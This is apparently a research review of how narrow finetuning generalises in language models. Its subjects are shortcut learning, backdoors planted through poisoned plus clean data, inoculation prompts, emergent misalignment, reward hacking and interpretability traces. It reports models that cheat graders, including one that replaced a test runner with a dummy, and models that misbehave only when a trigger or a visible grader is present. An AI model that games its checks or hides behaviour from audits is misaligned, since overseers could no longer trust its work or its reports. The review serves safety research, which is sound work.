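The paper tests this on an artificial task and on pretrained language models. The more extractable a feature was, the less evidence the models needed before they used it. This resolves the conflict, because a successful probe shows only that a feature is available. If word overlap is easier to extract than grammatical roles, a model needs many examples in which the two disagree before it relies on the roles instead.

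For the birthplace set, the number of Romans with German names that the trainers need therefore depends on how easily the model can read off the people's birthplaces. A few may be enough if this is easy. Village mayors would need more, because their birthplaces are harder to read off while the sound of a name is equally easy to read for everyone. Ghosal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between attention to an obscure subject and attention to the question.

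### Shortcuts of known strength

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) finetuned models to decide from a short biography whether a person was an attorney or a paralegal. Gender was the shortcut, and they controlled how strongly it predicted occupation with a number $p$ between 0.5 and 1. At $p = 0.95$, 95 per cent of the attorneys in the finetuning set were men and 95 per cent of the paralegals were women. At $p = 0.5$, gender did not predict occupation.

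In a second task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion of the solution. At test time, the researchers reversed the link in both tasks, so most attorneys were women and most of the opinions were misleading.

They finetuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The scores below are average AUROCs, where AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Chance is 0.5, and a score below that means the model ranks most pairs the wrong way round.

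| Task, with the link reversed at test | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.950 | 0.837 | 0.378 |
| Maths solutions | 0.783 | 0.585 | 0.077 |

Both scores fell far more between 0.75 and 0.95 than between 0.50 and 0.75. Matton and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain this. If the content of a text and the shortcut are independent once the label is known, an ideal model of the training data adds up the evidence from both:

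$$\log\frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid x)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid x)} = \text{content} + \log\frac{P(s \mid Y{=}1)}{P(s \mid Y{=}0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $s$ is the value of the shortcut, and "content" is the log-odds from the rest of the text. Suppose the content of a man's biography favours "paralegal" by 10 to 1. At $p = 0.75$, his gender divides these odds by 3, and the answer is still "paralegal". At $p = 0.95$, it divides them by 19, and the answer becomes "attorney". A model can therefore fail the reversed test even when nothing went wrong in its learning, because using the shortcut lowers the loss on the finetuning set.

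At $p = 0.95$, one example in twenty contradicts the shortcut, a far larger share than in MNLI, but the models still followed the shortcut. Counterexamples probably help only if the model can use another feature to predict their labels. RoBERTa large could identify who did what to whom, but small models have difficulty checking mathematical solutions, so the user's opinion remained the best predictor available to them.

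The scores of the same models before finetuning show how much of the shortcut came from earlier training.

| AUROC | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before finetuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Maths, finetuned at $p = 0.95$ | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Occupation, before finetuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, finetuned at $p = 0.95$ | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |

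The models already agreed with the user about the maths before finetuning on the task, and the biased data strengthened this habit only slightly. Finetuning on data in which the user's opinion was uninformative largely removed this habit, raising the reversed score from 0.113 to 0.783. But in the occupation task, finetuning created most of the reliance on gender.

A model that follows a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. To test this, Matton and colleagues made a version of each test example for every value of the shortcut, then averaged the model's predictions across the versions. For the occupation models finetuned at 0.95, this raised the reversed score to 0.945, the same as for models finetuned on balanced data. These models had learned to use the content of a biography, but gender affected their predictions more. In the maths task, averaging reached only 0.676, compared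 with 0.791 after balanced finetuning, so the shortcut seems to have displaced some learning of the intended feature. Each model had only one finetuning run per setting, so small differences between these scores may be noise.

### Examples that teach a trait only in company

In all these experiments, counterexamples pull the model away from the unwanted feature. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where counterexamples instead teach the model a harmful rule it would otherwise have missed. The name comes from homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

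The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output that is visibly unrelated to the trait. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and the researchers kept only the replies that were plain lists of integers, which they call poisoned examples. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model wrote without the instruction, for users with other names or no name.

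They then finetuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B with LoRA and asked them ordinary questions such as "Tell me a short story."

| Finetuning examples | German answers when the user is Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0% |
| The same 5,000, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 72.0% |
| 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean | 58.7% |

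The students trained on these mixtures answered in English when the user had another name or no name. They had learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Removing the names from every example eliminated the German answers in all nine settings the team tried.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to which feature the model links to German. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for whatever trace of German the lists contain. If the model links the trace to the task, it shouldn't speak German in a conversation about the weather. The clean examples have the same task without the trace, so only the name can account for it.

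Activation measurements in two of the students support this explanation. A system prompt telling the original model to answer in German shifts its activations by 736 units, and the researchers measured how far each student's activations had moved in that direction. The student trained only on poisoned examples had moved slightly for every user, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for the others. The student trained on the mixture had moved by 600 units for Michael, while its movement for other users was almost at right angles to the German direction.

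An experiment with images shows the shift in credit more directly. The researchers finetuned a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The set also contained the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch and with correct labels. Both the shape of the low digits and the patch therefore predicted the label 7. The network relied mostly on the shape. It labelled 83.5 per cent of low digits without the patch as 7, but only 9.8 per cent of high digits with the patch.

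Adding 9,000 correctly labelled low digits without the patch corrected the mistake about the shape. It also made the network classify 60.5 per cent of the high digits with the patch as 7, although no high digit had carried the false label. When the researchers added the same number of correctly labelled high digits instead, the share was 6.2 per cent, so the effect doesn't come simply from having more data.

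Subliminal learning isn't necessary for language models either. Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona for Michael in 8.1 per cent of its replies after training on 600 examples alone, with archaic bird names as the poisoned answers. Adding 20,000 modern-day names raised the rate to 71.9 per cent.

### A regression with two features

Ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights, reproduces the main result. The following is a simplified version of the model that Clarke and colleagues use. Each example has a task feature $u$ and a trigger feature $v$, both 0 or 1, and $y$ is 1 if the example carries the trait. The fit minimises

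$$\sum_i (y_i - w_{\text{task}}u_i - w_{\text{trig}}v_i)^2 + 10\,(w_{\text{task}}^2 + w_{\text{trig}}^2)$$

With 100 examples that all have the task, the trigger and the trait, nothing distinguishes the two features, so both get the same weight $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$100\,(1 - 2w) = 10\,w, \qquad w = \frac{100}{210} \approx 0.476$$

Now add 900 examples with the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. The conditions for the two weights become

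$$1010\,w_{\text{task}} + 100\,w_{\text{trig}} = 100, \qquad 100\,w_{\text{task}} + 110\,w_{\text{trig}} = 100$$

and their solution is 0.010 for the task and 0.900 for the trigger. Keeping the task at 0.476 would cost 204 in squared error on the new examples, while the trigger's weight of 0.9 costs only about 8 in penalty.

| Clean examples added to 100 poisoned ones | Weight of the task | Weight of the trigger |
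|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.840 |
| 900 | 0.010 | 0.900 |

A chat message from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trigger's weight determines how strongly the message elicits the trait. The 900 clean examples almost double that weight, even though none of them contains the trigger. If they contained neither the trigger nor the task, the weights would stay at 0.476.

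The simplified version doesn't explain why the students showed no trait at all before the researchers added clean data, since it gives the trigger half of the credit from the start. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so that a smaller weight on it does the same work at a lower penalty. The share of the trait that the trigger then elicits is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

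for $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples. Here $a$ and $c$ are the effective penalties on the task and the trigger, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Equal penalties of 10 with $q = 1$ give the numbers in the table. With the values that the paper uses for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 0.03. With 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples, it rises to 0.76.

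The factor $q$ fits the results of changing the clean data. With 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean ones, students answered Michael in German 33.6 per cent of the time. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero, and replacing half reduced it to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions.

The effect of a narrow set therefore depends on how it differs from the rest of the data. Someone who tested only the 5,000 poisoned lists would have judged them harmless. Mixing in general data can also be a poor safeguard if the mixture contains examples that closely resemble the narrow ones but lack their special feature.

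### What the regression leaves out

Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis and list several results it can't explain. In the regression, poisoned examples alone give the trigger almost no credit, however many there are. But with no clean data, Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model they tested, began to answer Michael in German after about 50,000 poisoned lists and always did so with 200,000.

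The formula also implies that more examples of both kinds should always strengthen the effect. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, which gives harmful or power-seeking answers to Michael, the student gave such answers 70 per cent of the time with about 5,000 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, and only 26 per cent of the time with 150,000 of each.

Batch size also matters, and the regression has no batches. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, or roughly one poisoned list in every two batches. With smaller batches, 500 poisoned lists did not teach it the backdoor at all. The regression also doesn't account for the optimiser. Student models trained on the number lists with plain gradient descent instead of Adam never answered in German, though they may have trained too little.

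The formula also matches the results poorly on which poisoned share has the strongest effect. For a set of fixed size, it puts that share at $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is one half if the clean examples match perfectly. The German rate peaked at 30 per cent in one series of runs and 35 per cent in another. Those peaks would fit a $q$ of 0.2 to 0.3, which is rather low for lists that differ mainly in the user's name.

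Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments cover only two small models, nearly always finetuned with LoRA on data the researchers built for the purpose. The language model that judged the bird experiment was lenient. When a person checked 220 of the replies it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5 per cent showed a coherent persona.

### Inoculation prompts

Trainers can also choose in advance which feature the model links to a behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompts, which are instructions in the training examples that ask for the unwanted behaviour. If the examples contain code that cheats on its tests, for instance, the prompt tells the model to hard-code a solution that passes them. The model can then learn to link the cheating to the instruction, which the trainers leave out when they use the model. In four settings, this reduced the unwanted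 behaviour without much loss of the abilities the examples were meant to teach.

Clarke and colleagues tested the same idea with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. After ordinary finetuning on them, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 54.0 per cent of unrelated questions. When every training example began with a sentence calling the model a malicious, evil assistant, the rate was 11.3 per cent in tests without that sentence and 53.4 per cent in tests with it. The model linked most of the misaligned behaviour to the sentence even though the training data contained no clean examples, perhaps because such an instruction is a far stronger feature for a pretrained model than the name Michael. The protection isn't reliable, since it disappeared when the team used a higher learning rate.

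Clean examples can turn a milder inoculation prompt into a trigger. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated criterion of a small task, for example by packing a definition with technical terms. The inoculation prompt told the assistant that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples showed the model before finetuning doing similar tasks honestly under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so the amount of training was the same. The figures are the percentages of answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned.

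| Prompt at test time | Untrained model | Poisoned examples only | 20% poisoned, 80% clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | 4.3 | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary assistant prompt | 4.3 | near the untrained rate | 4.5 |

Under a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but asked for nothing dishonest, the model trained on the mixture showed the behaviour at a rate of 9.5 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the untrained model. A user could therefore trigger part of the behaviour by accident. The clean examples again had to resemble the poisoned ones for the full effect. When general instructions replaced the clean examples, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7 per cent. With mathematical word problems it was 6.0 per cent, no higher than with the poisoned examples alone.

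Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* recommends a similar contrast as an improvement. Its method adds the inoculation prompt to the examples that show the unwanted trait and leaves it off the safe examples. In two tests with harmful advice, models trained this way misbehaved less on other subjects than models trained with the prompt on every example. A few distinct safe examples were enough if the trainers repeated them. This is compatible with the results of Clarke and colleagues, because the contrast teaches the model to link the trait to the prompt instead of the task. The trait becomes rarer under ordinary prompts, but it may become more common under the inoculation prompt and similar prompts.

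When examples with the unwanted trait were mistakenly sorted among the safe ones, and so lacked the prompt, the trait quickly began to appear without the prompt. Safe examples that received the prompt by mistake did comparatively little harm, and sometimes even weakened the trait when the prompt was present. In the regression, adding 100 examples that have the task and the trigger but not the trait likewise lowers the trigger's weight from 0.900 to 0.471.

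## What narrow finetuning changes outside its own subject

The experiments on inoculation prompts showed that finetuning on risky financial advice can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where harmful examples from one narrow subject make a model harmful in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They finetuned a chat model on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model then advised a bored user to take random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

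Finetuning on insecure code does not by itself make a model harmful in other tasks. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a cybersecurity class, and the model learned to supply it without this wider change. The harm seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which is helping if it writes insecure code for a class but not if it slips the code to an unsuspecting user.

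Even harmless training examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers finetuned a model to give birds their 19th-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then behaved like a person of that century on other subjects too. For example, it claimed that a woman's proper place is in the home.

### Why the general solution wins

A model finetuned on bad medical advice can fit that data equally well by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues call these the narrow and general solutions, and ask why finetuning produces the general one.

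They first had to produce a narrow solution for comparison, which proved hard. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither behaviour well. They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the finetuned model's predictions have moved from those of the original chat model. The team computed it only on text about other subjects. GPT-4o wrote this text by making a counterpart to each medical example in a field such as finance, with the same structure and both a correct and an incorrect answer.

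| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| The same advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing such side effects and reached a similar conclusion. Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data was not enough, and a simple penalty of this kind did better than more sophisticated methods. This may be because trainers can make the penalty as heavy as they like, while the influence of mixed-in examples is limited by their share of the data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, for example, got their most effective narrow model in one setup by setting the penalty's weight, $\lambda$,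 to a million.

A weak penalty can hide the problem without removing it. Some models trained with a lower $\lambda$ gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the weight changes from finetuning. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

The researchers also obtained a narrow solution by training on very few examples, repeated many times. About 4 different examples were enough with LoRA matrices of rank 1, the smallest possible, and 15 to 25 worked at rank 32. So an extremely narrow dataset can have narrower effects than a moderately narrow one. But the models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

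With both solutions in hand, the team compared them in three ways.

- Efficiency: they multiplied the learned weight changes by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data each time. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss with smaller weight changes, and that loss was lower than the best the narrow solution achieved.
- Stability: they replaced the learned weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise orthogonal to $x$. At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the narrow solution's loss rose more. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models turned into generally misaligned ones.
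- Weight in the pretraining distribution: in a talk on the later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, they report that the general solution alters predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same size does.

Efficiency here resembles feature strength in the linear model with two features. If pretraining has left the model with a strong general concept of misalignment, strengthening that concept slightly changes the answers a lot, and finetuning puts little pressure on the model to limit the change to medicine.

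It is still surprising that the general solution has a lower loss on medical questions, where both should give the same bad advice. In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model occasionally fails to recognise a question as medical, and that the loss punishes such misses severely. Suppose a narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95 per cent of the medical questions, but only 0.001 on the 5 per cent that it misses. A general model gives the bad answer 0.7 every time. Their average losses are

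$$\text{narrow: } 0.95\,(-\ln 0.9) + 0.05\,(-\ln 0.001) \approx 0.45, \qquad \text{general: } -\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$$

The general model has the lower loss even though it gives the bad answer a lower probability on average. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model unsure whether a question is medical could lean towards treating it as medical without becoming harmful on every other subject. The researcher had no measurements to settle this and offered the explanation only as a possibility.

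Another reader noted that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A finetuned model may learn that instruction more easily than a version that applies only under some condition. If so, the preference for the general solution comes partly from the dataset.

Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have little theoretical grounding and that they have not used them to predict how a new model will generalise. They also ran no pretraining experiments, so their account of where the general concept comes from remains a hypothesis.

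### How far the change spreads

The effects of finetuning spread somewhat less widely than the word "general" suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded the original model's activations for each prompt and measured their cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from the average activations for the finetuning prompts. They then finetuned the model and had another language model score the harmfulness of each of its answers from 0 to 100.

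Models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the finetuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before finetuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation. In the medical, financial and sports advice datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and could also explain the correlation. That explanation doesn't apply to the insecure-code dataset, where distance and open-endedness were not clearly linked.

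The format of the examples matters as well as their subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, for instance by turning a false rule about blood donation into a programming task, and rewrote insecure code as advice to a programmer. The code versions led to 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than the advice versions with the same content. This fits the result on distance, because the standard test consists of eight open-ended chat questions, which are more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

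Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction in activation space from each misaligned model and found that the directions were nearly the same for different datasets, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from the others also made them behave better. Li and colleagues confirmed the similarity for datasets in advice or chat format, but for Olmo-3.1-32B the directions from medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04, which is harder to reconcile with a single general concept of misalignment.

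The Olmo model finetuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the direction taken from that model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the one taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent. The insecure-code direction may reflect the code format more than any harm, in which case a shared concept could still exist. But the method that seemed to reveal that concept doesn't isolate it for every dataset.

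Li and colleagues also reject the popular explanation that finetuning gives the model an evil persona. When they instead told the original models to be evil, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average over four models. But the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, which is as strong as Olmo's correlation after finetuning.

Surface properties of the data can mislead researchers about how lasting the change from finetuning is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length explained most of why a handful of good examples at first appeared to undo misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again.

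### The same data at different points in pretraining

The effect also depends on exactly when pretraining stops. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, finetuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo3, an open model, on insecure code. They then measured how much probability each finetuned checkpoint gave to misaligned options in multiple-choice versions of everyday questions. Finetuning on the same data raised this probability for some checkpoints and slightly lowered it for others, and the direction switched repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

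Wen and colleagues saw similar jumps in tests without finetuning. In one, the prompt contained sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 81 per cent of these final sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, and a single further training step barely changed its answers, so the researchers rule out ordinary noise. They suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the representations that finetuning builds on break and recover during pretraining.

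Wen and colleagues' result resembles that of Yang and Park, whose pretrained models had nearly the same loss but generalised very differently after identical finetuning. It also weakens the idea that models always learn the general solution, since a checkpoint that becomes safer after training on insecure code has evidently not learned it. But Wen and colleagues used models without any chat training and measured small shifts in probability, not written answers, so their result doesn't show that a finished chat model is as unpredictable.

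### Cheating that stays within graded tasks

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a narrow misbehaviour called reward hacking, in which it earns a high score by cheating the program that grades its work. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus on tasks that invited such cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the starting checkpoint never did, in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face.

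According to Astral Codex Ten, Hacker Opus did no worse than ordinary Opus on alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. The prospect of a grade works much like the name Michael in the experiments on homeopathic learning. An audit that used only ordinary conversations would miss the misbehaviour.

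Astral Codex Ten compares this with the insecure code written for a cybersecurity class in the study by Betley and colleagues. If the model treats cheating as part of passing a test, learning to cheat may teach it little about how to treat users, just as learning to write insecure code for a class does. The blog presents this explanation as a guess.

An independent study also found cheating without general misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied programming tasks with graders that the models could fool. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some new tasks, mostly programming ones. But their scores stayed close to zero on all but one of six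 misalignment tests, which included tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Kimi had sometimes failed the remaining test before this training too.

Yudelson and Ivanov made both models broadly misaligned through ordinary supervised finetuning on data like that of Betley and colleagues. One of their hypotheses is that a model trained on a few tricks that always work learns that it is a cheater, while a model trained on a wide range of tricks learns to use them without changing its character. If so, narrower training would have broader effects. They consider this explanation somewhat post hoc and can't rule out that they trained too little.

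Other experiments with reinforcement learning did produce general misalignment. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. They had first finetuned the models on documents that described the possible cheats, a step that Yudelson and Ivanov left out. That step can't be essential, because *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose after reward hacking whether models learned of the cheats from such documents or from a prompt. In the discussion of Yudelson and Ivanov's study, one researcher recalled several earlier failed attempts that nobody had published. The published results may therefore make the effect look more reliable than it is.

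### Reading the subject off unrelated text

Narrow finetuning also leaves traces in a model's activations on inputs where its behaviour looks normal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses text unrelated to the finetuning set to compare a model's activations before and after finetuning, assuming no access to the finetuning data.

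First, they run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each. They subtract one from the other and average over the samples, separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Because the samples cover different subjects, changes that depend on the text tend to average out, leaving what finetuning adds regardless of the text.

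Second, they turn this vector into words. Patchscope, the better of their two decoding methods, uses a prompt containing a few arbitrary tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes next. They scale the difference vector and insert it at the last position, and the model's predictions then show which tokens the vector resembles.

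Third, they steer the finetuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at every token while it answers ordinary requests, such as one for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They use the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

| Finetuning | Tokens decoded from the difference | Reply to the request for a joke, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists that pass on a love of cats (Qwen2.5 7B) | cat, tiger, kitty | offers cat-themed coffee |
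| Risky financial advice (Qwen2.5 7B) | stocks, options, investments | recommends high-growth stocks |
| Invented facts about baking (Gemma 3 1B) | Culinary, masterful | describes a method for baking a cake |

The cat example is the most striking because the finetuning set contained only numbers. The method recovers what the model learned from the data even if it never appears explicitly in the data.

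Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 finetuned models, built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice. The other seven were the cat model and six that had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning subject.

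To check that the traces were informative without relying on their own reading, the researchers gave the traces to another language model, GPT-5, and asked it to work out the purpose of the finetuning. GPT-5 could also question the models from before and after finetuning. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

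| What GPT-5 received | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces were far more useful than extra questions. The main exception was the secret-word game, where the models' replies in conversation openly revealed what they had learned.

The trace was still readable when mixed with much larger changes. For five sets of false facts, the researchers compared the finetuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. GPT-5 identified the narrow finetuning about as well as before. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace, and finetuning vision-language models for a whole field left a weaker trace than narrow finetuning did.

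### Overfitting to a constant subject

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting. If every finetuning text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. This representation doesn't need to depend on whether the current text is about baking, because no other text contributes to the loss. Models may learn the general solution in emergent misalignment for a similar reason, since it also leaves out a condition that the finetuning data never test.

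They tested this by removing the trace. If $P$ projects onto the direction $\bar\delta$, they replace the finetuned model's activations with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

Restoring the original model's activations along only that one direction raised the loss on the finetuning data in all three models, so the trace was helping there. On ordinary pretraining text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the trace does harm elsewhere. It rose slightly for Gemma, but replacing the activations along other directions had about the same effect, because finetuning had changed Gemma so much that restoring any part of its old activations disturbed it.

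If the trace appears because all the finetuning data is about one subject, mixing in other subjects should weaken it. To test this, the researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in as many as 80,000 samples of web text.

- Llama 3.2 1B: adding just 4,000 samples brought the trace down to the level of the original model, but the finetuned model also absorbed the false facts less well.
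- Qwen3 1.7B: the trace faded as they added more text, although a few relevant tokens remained even in the largest mixture. The loss of the false facts was much smaller than in Llama.
- Gemma 3 1B: the trace also faded steadily, again with a much smaller loss of the false facts.

With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, GPT-5's average score was no longer above 2 for any of the models. Using fewer finetuning documents also weakened the trace, but the model then learned the false facts less well.

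Mixing thus seems to work far better against traces than against emergent misalignment, though the two experiments are not quite comparable. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on small models trained on false facts, and they added ordinary web text instead of good advice. A trace that GPT-5 can no longer identify may also remain detectable by a better method.

### Narrowly finetuned models as research proxies

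Safety researchers often use narrow finetuning to give a model a known flaw, such as a false belief or a hidden aim, and then test whether their methods can detect or remove it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of others. The flaws that worry them would arise in models trained on a broad mixture of data, so the results are useful only if model organisms are similar enough to those models. Some researchers who build model organisms doubt that they are, for three main reasons.

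The first argument is that a narrow dataset underspecifies behaviour on other subjects, because it lacks the examples that would correct unusual behaviour there. Emergent misalignment is the standard example. The mixing experiments partly contradict this argument, because general misalignment appeared even when five sixths of the examples were good advice on other subjects. Adding broad data therefore does not automatically correct what a model learns from the narrow data.

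The second is salience, meaning that a narrowly finetuned model represents its training subject too strongly. Researchers who had implanted false facts in models noticed that the models brought up those facts in conversations only loosely related to the subject. This made the models too easy a test for methods of detecting hidden knowledge. The evidence for salience is strong, because the traces that Minder and colleagues found measure it directly, and broad chat training hardly produces them. A method that finds a hidden aim in a narrowly finetuned model may therefore be detecting an artefact of how the researchers implanted that aim.

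Third, what a model learns from narrow finetuning may be fragile, holding up less well when the context changes. The doubters present this more as a suspicion. One researcher who had trained models to hide an ability behind a password later compared finetuning with training from scratch on a toy task, and found that the finetuned behaviour was more fragile. He guessed that the original study had underestimated, by a factor of 2 to 10, the number of examples needed to bring the ability back.

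In a newer example, *Shallow Beliefs* finetuned a model on documents meant to prevent reward hacking from leading to misalignment. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief, yet reward hacking still made it misaligned. Documents of the same kind did influence what the model learned from reinforcement learning when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one. So how fragile an implanted belief is may depend on whether it conflicts with what the model already believes.

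Defenders of narrow finetuning experiments reply that narrow finetuning also happens outside research. AI companies let customers finetune models on their own small datasets, and narrow experiments are realistic for those models. The companies' own post-training is also much narrower than pretraining. One researcher went further and argued that every training method except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that the leading companies' products show the same odd fixations and fragility as narrowly finetuned models.

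The comparison with chat training counts against the strongest version of this reply. Chat training is narrower than pretraining, but apparently broad enough to leave few readable traces. Companies now use long reinforcement learning on programming tasks. This training is narrower in subject than chat training, and Minder and colleagues did not test it. Results on reward hacking suggest that such training can have unwanted effects, but they differ on how far those effects reach.

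Another reply is that researchers can expect an effect to carry over if they understand why it occurs. A theory of subliminal learning predicts the effect under stated conditions, regardless of the rest of the training. This argument is weaker for emergent misalignment, because Soligo and colleagues have not shown that stability and efficiency predict how a new model will generalise.

A more modest defence is that some future misaligned models may share the unusual properties of today's model organisms. A model that schemes against its developers might represent its scheming strongly even in unrelated conversations, or scheme only in certain contexts. Methods that work on the model organisms might then work on such a model too, but this assumes that the two are alike, which is the point in dispute.

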